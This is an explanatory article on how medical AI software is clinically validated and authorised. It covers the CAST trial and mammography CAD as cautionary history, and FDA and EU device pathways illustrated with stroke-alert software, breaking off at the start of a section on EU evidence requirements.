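# Clinical validation of medical AI before deployment: evidence standards, approval and cost

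## Why medicine asks for evidence before use

Clinical validation means showing, with data from patients, that a medical product does what its manufacturer claims. In medical AI the product is usually software, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, or drafts an answer to a clinical question. In most countries a company needs a regulator's authorisation to sell such software as a medical device. Regulators judge the evidence against the product's intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product does, who uses it, for which patients and in what setting. For example, good results on adults' chest X-rays don't show that a product works for children.

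Medicine began asking for this kind of proof decades before the software existed, because some treatments that doctors had good reason to think would work had failed.

### How proof of effect became law

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women had taken mostly outside the United States, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and an FDA reviewer had already kept it off the US market under the 1938 law, but the scandal gave Congress the votes to pass the amendments. Manufacturers then had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute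 defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

Medical devices generally did not need FDA review before sale until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. By then the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive sold without any FDA review, had caused serious infections in many of its users. The amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk and required "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, a looser standard than the one for drugs. Device regulations accept partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories as well as controlled trials, and most devices that need review reach the market by comparison with one already on sale. AI software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment generally falls under device law, so the looser standard applies to it.

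For most of medical history, doctors decided what to believe about a treatment by relying on the opinion of senior colleagues and on reasoning from how the body works. Evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s by a group at McMaster University in Canada, ranked those two sources lowest. It ranked highest randomised controlled trials, which assign patients, clinicians or sites by chance to use a treatment or not, and systematic reviews that pool such trials. Studies that only observe what happens to patients came in between. Random assignment matters because, if doctors choose who gets a new treatment, those patients may be younger, healthier or richer than the rest. Researchers will then overestimate what the treatment does, as Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*.

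The ranking has critics. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, defend it as a protection for patients but concede that it has neglected the values and needs of patients and clinicians. Genin and Grote list philosophers who doubt that randomisation deserves its rank, or that a doctor can learn much about patients elsewhere from a trial's average result, and this second doubt matters a great deal for software.

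### A drug case: CAST

After a heart attack, the damaged muscle often produces extra beats, and patients with many extra beats die suddenly more often than those with few. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to infer that they would also prevent deaths, and many doctors prescribed them for that reason in the 1980s. The FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a different and more dangerous disturbance, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

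The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this inference. From June 1987, its 27 centres enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and still had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Every patient first took the drugs open-label. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only those who responded were then randomly assigned to drug or placebo. The trial therefore compared drug and placebo only in people for whom the treatment had visibly worked.

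In April 1989 the organisers stopped both drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients taking them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo.

Little except a count of deaths would have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups. A single doctor could not have noticed it either. Among twenty such patients, one or two deaths would be expected in ten months on the drugs, compared with one or none without them, and a death in a patient with a damaged heart would not seem unusual. The extra beats were a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the result people care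 about. Death, illness and readmission to hospital are patient outcomes, results that matter to patients in themselves. CAST is the standard warning against assuming that an improvement in the surrogate means an improvement in the outcome.

Philosophers of medicine usually conclude from the flecainide case that statistical evidence from trials should outrank reasoning from mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents this reading, which it takes from Jeremy Howick, alongside Bennett Holman's objection that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the case too badly to support such a general lesson. Holman has a point. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease, so anyone reasoning from mechanism had evidence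 of the danger. Still, weighing that danger against a plausible benefit could not show how many deaths the drug caused, and it took a comparison group to measure that.

### A software case: computer-aided detection in mammography

Medicine went through something similar with software, more slowly and with lower stakes. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might be cancer, and the radiologist then decides whether any of them need a closer look. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms. In 2001, US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. The following year Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

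The large studies of CAD's effects in ordinary clinics came afterwards. To score the readings, researchers needed a reference standard, the best available determination of whether a woman had cancer. They couldn't biopsy every healthy woman, so they counted a woman as having cancer if a cancer registry recorded a diagnosis within about a year of her mammogram. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged positive, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged negative.

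| Mammograms from | Number | Sensitivity without and with CAD | Specificity without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002, 43 facilities | 429,345 | 80.4% and 84.0% (within chance) | 90.2% and 87.2% |
| 1998–2006, 90 centres | 1.6 million | no change | 91.9% and 91.4% |
| 2003–2009, 66 facilities | 625,625 | 87.3% and 85.3% (within chance) | 91.4% and 91.6% |

The percentages in the top row compare seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. Biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The apparent gain in sensitivity rested on only 156 mammograms from women with cancer, and the researchers estimated that it would take about 750,000 mammograms to determine whether the gain was real. The middle row comes from a later analysis summarised in NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.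 In that analysis, recalls for further tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the 2015 study in the bottom row, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. By then CAD was costing the US health system more than $400 million a year.

CAD's early promise faded partly because radiologists had to dismiss so many false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. In 1,000 women it would then reveal one cancer that the radiologist would have missed, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. People who see that many false marks learn to discount them. An earlier experiment had also found that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality when the software had left it unmarked. This may be why, among 107 radiologists who read mammograms with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. That was a subgroup result,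 however, and the researchers advised caution about it.

These studies were observational, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder cases. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a large randomised trial of 31,057 women, was more favourable to CAD. It found that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. But that trial tested CAD as a replacement for a second radiologist. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so CAD was added to the usual reading, where it brought no measurable gain in accuracy. These results don't establish how well later deep-learning products work, because those are different programs.

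### The three parts of clinical evaluation

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, published guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance divides evaluation into valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation. Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that reads chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments and flags a suspected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at that image sooner.

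A valid clinical association is an accepted or demonstrated link between the software's output and the condition. For this product, the company can cite textbooks, because air that escapes around the lung leaves a visible edge on the X-ray. A company that claimed to detect depression from voice recordings would need its own studies to establish the link. Even a valid association does not guarantee a benefit, since extra heartbeats were linked to sudden death and suppressing them still killed people.

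Analytical validation means showing that the software reliably turns its input into the correct output. Much of this is ordinary software testing. Engineers check that the software can read files from every make of X-ray machine it is intended to work with, that the same image always gets the same score, and that a cropped or sideways image produces an error message instead of a reassuring result.

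Clinical validation means showing that the output is accurate and useful for the intended use in the intended patients. A company testing software that detects collapsed lungs might collect X-rays from 1,000 adults at emergency departments that supplied no data for development. A panel of three radiologists, using CT scans where these exist, decides who has a collapsed lung, and the panel's verdict is the reference standard. If 50 of the 1,000 have one and the software flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is also 90%. But it has wrongly flagged the remaining 95, so only 45 of its 140 flags, about a third, are correct. That share is the positive predictive value, and it falls further where the condition is rarer.

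The forum's guidance accepts sensitivity and specificity as measures of clinical validation, so a product can satisfy all three parts without anyone knowing whether patients fare better. The 1,000 X-rays don't show whether anyone got treatment sooner. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) make this point in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* about a real product, IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Its trial measured accuracy against expert readers, so it remained a hypothesis that diagnosis in primary care reduces disease progression or gets patients to a specialist sooner.

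### Tested performance or understood mechanism

Many modern programs are opaque even to the people who build them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that this alone should not disqualify them from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and they have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Knowledge of the body is patchy, and confident theories about it have often been wrong. Much of accepted medicine would therefore fail the test if it had to be explained the way some people want software to be. Requiring explanations could also do harm if hospitals chose a less accurate program because its reasoning was easier to follow. London would still have regulators confine even an accurate system to the specific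 tasks on which it has been tested.

CAST supports London's argument. Doctors had a clear and widely accepted explanation for why the drugs should help, but more patients died taking them than taking placebo.

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that the accuracy of medical AI software in one study does not by itself justify relying on it for other people, at other times or in other workflows. Part of their argument is mathematical. If two explanations of the data fit every observation equally well, more observations of the same kind can never show which is correct.

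The chest X-ray product shows how this could go wrong. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube through the chest wall, and the tube is visible on an X-ray. Many of the stored images labelled "pneumothorax" will therefore show patients who already have a tube. A program that has learned to recognise tubes would score well on those images, and on images from a second hospital where the same is true. It would then miss newly arrived patients who have not yet been given a tube, the people the software is meant to help diagnose. Testing it on ten thousand more images from the same archives would not expose the fault, but someone who suspected the tubes could find it quickly by scoring the images without tubes separately.

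Doctors also sometimes apply drug trial results to kinds of patients the trials did not study. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they extended the CAST result from people who had recently had a heart attack to people with cardiomyopathies, thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease.

London could answer that the remedy is to test again in each new setting. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose something close to that: hospitals should check a model locally and keep checking it, because one successful test on outside data neither guarantees that the model will work elsewhere nor shows that it is useful. This is sensible, but testers still need to know what performance depends on to decide which patients to include and which subgroups to score separately. The two positions are closer than they first look, because the objection requires knowing the conditions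 under which the software works, and well-chosen tests can reveal those without anyone examining the program's inner workings. London's case against demanding an explanation therefore still holds, but one good accuracy figure is not an adequate substitute for an explanation.

### How far software resembles a drug

Software changes, whereas a tablet of flecainide today contains the same molecule that the CAST patients took. All seven facilities that adopted CAD in the earliest of the three mammography studies used one product, ImageChecker, and the manufacturer had updated it by the time the results appeared in 2007. A defender of the product could reply that the study concerned an old version. Morley and colleagues expect AI systems to update themselves after their initial review, which would make the problem worse. They add that many of the clinical problems in question have no clear gold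 standard to score a program against.

The value of medical software also depends on who uses it. Genin and Grote describe an experiment by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with the help of an AI. Less experienced dermatologists tended to accept its advice even when they had been confident of a different answer, and they benefited a good deal. Experienced dermatologists gained only marginally, and when they gave up a diagnosis they had been confident in, the AI tended to mislead them. A trial with mainly junior dermatologists would therefore overstate the software's value to a department of senior ones. Physicians may also compete with the program, which distorts a comparison in another way.

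A medical AI tool's effect also depends on where it is used. McCradden and colleagues cite Madeleine Clare Elish's research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that warns of sepsis. The system's effect relied heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond to the warnings. A hospital that bought the software but had no nurses in that role could not assume it would get the same effect.

McCradden and colleagues still compare medical AI with drugs, because they think drugs are more like software than people suppose. A drug can help, kill or do nothing, depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient. Researchers first explore to find the limits within which it is useful, and then run a trial to confirm that, within those limits, it does more good than the alternatives. The same sequence suits the chest X-ray product. The score at which it raises a flag corresponds to the dose, and the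 instructions on who must respond, and how fast, are as much a part of the treatment as the code.

Much of the drug model carries over to medical AI: a stated use, early studies to find the right conditions, a fair comparison with current care, and surveillance after release. The record suggests that companies should not skip the comparison with current care, though it may be the part they would most like to skip. McCradden and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that went through clinical trials did not prove superior to standard care. But one successful trial does not settle the matter for as long as the product is on sale, as the drug model assumes, because a trial of software is evidence about one version, with one kind of user, in one kind of hospital.

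### An open standard in 2026

*Show us the evidence for the value of medical AI*, an editorial in the April 2026 issue of *Nature Medicine*, argues that claims of clinical impact are multiplying in journals and product materials despite "no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" (quoted in Tangermann, *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*). As a result, it says, medical AI is often adopted before the evidence is ready.

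Some kinds of medical AI have more evidence behind them than others. The cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* that software for medical images has been tested in many randomised trials, while generative AI, the kind that writes text, lacks them. Even for diagnostic software, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of 275 records, found that much of the evidence still measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes. According to Lunde (2026), 1,357 AI medical devices have been cleared in the US, but only 3 have been tested on patient outcomes.

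The editors want a common framework for evaluating these tools. Brady, in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, reports that they would hold validation to the same standard as drug development and would match the evidence to the strength of the claim. The second demand is more useful because it requires different evidence for different claims. If the company with the chest X-ray software says only that it detects a collapsed lung, a sound study of accuracy in emergency patients could be enough. A claim that it speeds up the radiologists' work would need what the editors call implementation studies, to show that the tool fits into the department without new delays, burdens or harms. A claim that fewer patients die would need a comparison of deaths with and without the software.

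## Finding the route to market in the United States

A company that wants to sell medical AI in the United States first writes down the software's intended use. It then works out whether that use makes the software legally a medical device and, if so, which kind of FDA review applies. These decisions largely determine how much the company must test the software on patient data before selling it.

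In February 2018, for example, the FDA permitted the company Viz.ai to market stroke software called ContaCT. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can pull the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy), but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. ContaCT examines CT angiograms, which are scans of the blood vessels, and alerts a specialist by phone when it suspects such a blockage.

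### Writing the intended use

Viz.ai claimed very little for ContaCT. According to the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, the software only notifies a neurovascular specialist about emergency CT angiograms of the brain. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way, and the specialist must look at the full-quality images on a diagnostic viewer before making any decision about care. The labelling limits the software to patients older than 22.

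These limits reduced what Viz.ai had to prove. The company ran no reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software, because ContaCT's only diagnostic output was the alert. The FDA also reasoned that a blockage the software missed would leave the patient no worse off, since usual care would still find it. That reasoning holds only while doctors work as the intended use assumes. A stroke team could become reassured by the absence of an alert, as some radiologists seem to have been by unmarked areas on mammograms.

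### Deciding whether the software is a device

In US law a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software from that definition. Four are software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying data. The fifth is some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide on care. To qualify, decision support must meet all four criteria that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

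1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

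ContaCT fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan. Software that read the radiologist's written report instead could still be a device. The FDA gives a very similar example, a program that uses the reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. That program is a device because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency, when the doctor has little time to check the reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

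The boundary can be narrow even without an emergency. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the readings form a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information.

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 version, one specific answer or a risk score was enough to make software a device. The FDA still holds that such an output fails the third criterion, but it now chooses not to enforce the device rules (called "enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

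In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The company could sell it without review, at the FDA's discretion. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would need authorisation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA does not say where the line falls between these two time frames, and that it can withdraw its discretion later.

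Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance on software that gives a single recommendation, within the same overall approach, while JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls the January changes a significant shift. Both descriptions are fair, depending on the product. Nothing changed for stroke alerts, but a company selling long-range risk scores may no longer need any review before sale.

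Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a plain description of its data and validation results, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. In effect, this leaves doctors to check the clinical validation, though they may have neither the time nor the training.

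### Documentation tools, wellness products and chatbots

A program that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note for the doctor to correct generally counts as record-keeping, so it falls outside device law. The FDA also does not regulate software that summarises a radiologist's own findings for a report, even if it suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, as long as someone reviews and finalises the text. If the same software examines the image to produce the findings, it is a device.

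In January 2026, the FDA considerably widened the range of wellness products that can be sold without its review. It had earlier warned WHOOP that a wearable estimating blood pressure was a medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the revised wellness guidance largely abandons that position. A wristband may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose without review if it is non-invasive, makes no disease claims and doesn't prompt specific medical action. It may suggest seeing a professional but may not call the reading abnormal. A wristband that warned its wearer of a stroke would still be a medical device.

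General chatbots are harder to classify. Device status depends on the maker's intended use, so companies selling all-purpose assistants have generally stayed outside device law, even though many people ask those assistants about their symptoms. The exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot sold to advise patients on treatment would be a device. A chatbot for doctors could in principle qualify for the exemption, but it would have to show the basis for its answers and could not be used for scans or emergencies.

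The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any device that uses generative AI. In March, the agency gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers but is not permission to sell. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes no change of policy.

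### Risk class and route

Most class I devices, those with the lowest risk, need no review before sale. Class II devices, which include most AI software, usually need 510(k) clearance, and class III devices generally need premarket approval. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a third route, De Novo classification. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

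**510(k) clearance.** Suppose a second company wants to sell a stroke alert. It must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. It chooses ContaCT as the predicate and compares the two products' intended uses. If the new product also diagnosed the stroke, that would be a new intended use, and the company could not get clearance based on ContaCT.

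If the uses match, the company compares the technology. ContaCT traces the large arteries, measures how far the contrast dye extends along them and sends an alert if the length falls short of a fixed threshold. The new product might instead use a neural network that classifies the whole scan. That is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. It probably raises none here, since reviewers would still want to know how many blockages the software misses and how many false alarms it sends. The company then supplies data showing that its product is as safe and effective as ContaCT. For AI software this usually means tests on stored patient data, sometimes with a reader study. The route doesn't in itself require a clinical trial.

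**De Novo classification.** Viz.ai had no predicate in 2017. Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, according to the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Viz.ai asked the agency to put ContaCT in class II instead. The FDA can agree if it can write special controls (binding rules for that type of device) that provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These add to the general controls for all devices, such as reporting injuries.

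For stroke alerts and similar software, the special controls require accuracy tests of the software alone and evidence that it improves triage, for example by shortening the time until a specialist looks at the scan. The company must also test enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance separately for each. A De Novo request usually needs more clinical evidence than a 510(k) because there is no earlier device to compare the product with. Once the FDA grants the request, the product can serve as a predicate for others.

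**Premarket approval.** The FDA considers general and special controls insufficient for class III devices, so the company must use evidence on its own device to establish reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Companies normally need clinical investigations to show this, and they submit the study protocols and all complications along with the results. The FDA refers the first device of a kind to an outside advisory panel.

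Strictly speaking, the FDA approves a device only through premarket approval. It clears a 510(k) device and grants a De Novo request, though companies and journalists often call any authorised product "FDA-approved". Clearance means that the FDA found the product equivalent to another device, so how much a hospital can infer from clearance depends partly on how well that other device was tested.

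The FDA can also reclassify a whole type of device. CAD software for mammography began in class III. In June 2018 the agency proposed moving it to class II, along with similar software for lung nodules, breast ultrasound and tooth decay. It received two comments and completed the change in January 2020. The special controls require evidence that the software improves readers' performance, but a company can meet that requirement with a reader study on stored cases, without testing the software in ordinary practice.

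### What the first stroke alert had to show

Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. The reference standard was the majority verdict of neuroradiologists on whether each scan showed a blockage. ContaCT's sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity 89.6%. Viz.ai could leave out scans with metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed contrast, so the figures apply to technically good scans.

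The evidence on speed was weaker, because only 85 of the 300 cases had a hospital report that recorded when the radiologist told a specialist. In 44 of those 85, the patient had a blockage that ContaCT also found. For these patients, usual care took an average of 58.7 minutes to notify a specialist and ContaCT took 7.3 minutes. ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The FDA accepted that this subset might be biased but judged the gap too large for bias to explain.

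The study did not measure whether patients got treatment sooner or recovered better. To link earlier notification to those outcomes, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. At that rate, 51 minutes would add about seven months per patient, but only if every minute of earlier notice led to a minute of earlier treatment. Time to notification is therefore a surrogate, though a better one than the extra heartbeats in CAST, because researchers had already measured how delay harms stroke patients.

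### How far a chain of predicates can stretch

A 510(k) compares a product with its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. Small losses can add up along the way. Imagine that the first device finds 90% of blockages and that reviewers accept a successor as equivalent if it finds three percentage points fewer. After four such steps the newest product finds 78%, although no single comparison looked alarming. (The FDA sets no fixed margin of this kind.)

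*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the AI devices traced back to devices that used no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from the predicate to the new device, which the researchers saw as a safety concern. A product can therefore be several comparisons away from anything that researchers tested in patients for the same purpose.

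Defenders of the system can reply that special controls apply to every product of a type, so each newcomer must pass its own tests. Later stroke alerts support this argument. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92.9% on 308 scans from 14 US hospitals. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* reports 89.4% and 87.4% on 400 scans. The products can't be ranked from these figures because the scans differed, but accuracy has not fallen since ContaCT.

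The reply is less convincing about benefit. Brainomix reported that its alerts went out within three minutes, and the makers of StrokeSENS reported an average processing time of 45 seconds. Neither figure shows how long the specialist would otherwise have waited. The argument that a fast alert helps patients still rests on the 44 patients and published literature used at the start of the chain.

Special controls also vary widely in strength. iSchemaView's RAPID software measures blood flow in stroke patients' brains. Innolitics' *iSchemaView RAPID* places it in a class of image-processing software. In the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, the special controls for that class are voluntary standards for image formats and a test pattern, and they don't require clinical testing. To support a claim that RAPID helps select patients for thrombectomy, however, iSchemaView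 used retrospective clinical data. Anyone checking a cleared product should therefore look at both the rules for its class and the tests of the product itself.

The low number of recalls offers only limited reassurance. The 2023 predicate study found few recalls that might have involved the AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also found that recalls were uncommon, but they came soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. Recalls would also be rare if hospitals rarely noticed the software's mistakes.

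### Asking the FDA first, and writing the submission

Before paying for a study, a company can use the FDA's voluntary pre-submission process. The company sends a description of the product, the draft intended use, the proposed study and specific questions. The FDA replies in writing and will also meet with the company on request. The maker of a stroke alert might ask whether ContaCT is a suitable predicate, how many scans and hospitals the study needs, and who should set the reference standard. The advice doesn't commit the FDA to clearing the product, but it's much better to learn at this stage that reviewers will want a reader study.

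The submission describes how the algorithm works, where the test data came from, and how experts determined the right answers. It reports performance with confidence intervals, overall and for important subgroups, and analyses what could go wrong with the software. For stroke alerts, the special controls also require labelling that names the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail, and that summarises the tests in detail. The public sees less than the reviewers do; in ContaCT's published summary, for example, the FDA blacked out the goals that the sensitivity and specificity had to exceed.

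FDA guidance is not binding, even when it is final, but special controls are. As of late 2026, the guidance on decision support and on wellness products is final, as is the August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices. These plans let companies make listed changes without a new application. According to Scott, Prebula and Kontos in *AI as health care*, broader guidance on such plans for all devices was still on the FDA's list to finalise in 2026.

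The FDA's most detailed advice on AI submissions is its January 2025 guidance on managing AI software over its whole life. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the guidance is still a draft, but companies would be unwise to ignore it. According to IntuitionLabs, the draft suggests validating on data from at least three geographically diverse US sites, one more than Viz.ai used.

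On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra. That guidance was the FDA's edition of a 2017 document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The forum's own version remains in place, and the decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers readers to it.

### How a few words change the route

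The same stroke program could reach hospitals by several routes, depending on how its maker describes it. The routes below are the likely ones, and the FDA would decide each case on its details.

| Intended use | Likely route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage while a radiologist reads every scan as usual | 510(k), with ContaCT or a similar product as predicate | Accuracy on stored scans, and faster triage |
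| Marks the suspected blockage to help the radiologist find it | 510(k), under the rules for detection and diagnosis software | Accuracy on stored scans, and better readings by clinicians who use the software |
| Helps select patients for thrombectomy | 510(k), if a suitable predicate exists | Clinical data that support using the measurements to choose patients |
| Passes scans as normal so that no radiologist reads them | De Novo or premarket approval | Probably a study in the hospitals and patients it is meant for |
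| Lists guideline options for preventing a second stroke, with sources, for a doctor to review at a routine visit | None, if it meets all four exemption criteria | None before sale |

In the second row, the company has added only a mark on the image, but the product no longer fits the class for alerts, because software in that class must not direct the user to a location on the scan. The company must now show that clinicians with the intended training and experience read scans better with the software, which often requires a reader study. The product in the fourth row fits none of the existing classes for radiology software that alerts, detects or diagnoses, because those classes cover only software used where a clinician still reviews the scan.

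The third row is RAPID's claim. Two major stroke trials, DAWN and DEFUSE 3, used RAPID as their only imaging tool for choosing patients, according to Endovascular Today's *FDA Clears iSchemaView's Rapid Imaging Platform*. The trials randomly assigned these patients to thrombectomy or standard care, and those assigned to thrombectomy did better. This is much stronger evidence than most AI software has, because it concerns how patients fared. But neither trial compared RAPID with another method of choosing patients, so the results don't show that RAPID is better.

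A company can't get the lighter review by writing a modest intended use and then advertising a bolder one, because the FDA can also treat marketing as evidence of intended use. If Viz.ai promoted ContaCT as a way to rule out stroke, it would be selling the software for a use the FDA hasn't authorised.

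## Getting certified in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A company with FDA clearance for a stroke alert needs separate permission to sell it in Europe. The EU has no central agency that authorises medical devices. Each member state can designate notified bodies, many of them private companies, which assess devices for a fee. A certificate from any notified body lets the company sell the device in every member state. Notified bodies apply the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), in force for new products since May 2021. The EU wrote it after a French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a certificate from a German notified body.

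### From classification to the CE mark

The company first works out the product's risk class from its "intended purpose", EU law's term for intended use. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb, and most other medical software is in class I, where the manufacturer usually certifies its own product.

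EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support that a doctor can check. A program that matches guideline options for preventing a second stroke to a patient's record may need no FDA review, but in the EU it would probably fall in class IIa or higher.

The risk class of stroke-alert software is debatable. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), through which national regulators agree on guidance, lists software that analyses images for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III. A company whose software only sends alerts could argue for class IIb because a radiologist still reads every scan, so a missed alert is unlikely to cause a death by itself. The notified body has to agree to the class, and a national authority settles disputes.

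Next the company writes a clinical evaluation plan. The plan states which patients the software is for, what benefit it should bring, how the company will measure that benefit and what level of risk is acceptable. The company then gathers the existing data, judges their quality, runs new studies to fill the gaps and sets out its conclusions in a clinical evaluation report.

The notified body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and updating software and for handling complaints. It also reviews the technical file, which contains the design, the risk analysis, the test results and the clinical evaluation report. It reviews the file of every class III product, but in the lower classes it may review a sample of the company's range. If the evidence is limited in places, the notified body can narrow the intended purpose or require a further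 study by a set date.

The certificate lasts up to five years. The company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product with the notified body's number beside it, and can then start selling it. The notified body audits the company at least once a year.

Clinical evaluation continues after the product goes on sale. The maker of a stroke alert might compare a year's alerts at several hospitals with the patients' final diagnoses, then update the clinical evaluation report with the results. Makers of class IIb and III devices must also write a safety report every year.

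Notified bodies have not always applied these rules in the same way. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation on how they carry out assessments. *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), from the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomed the regulation as a step towards predictability.

### How much clinical evidence is enough

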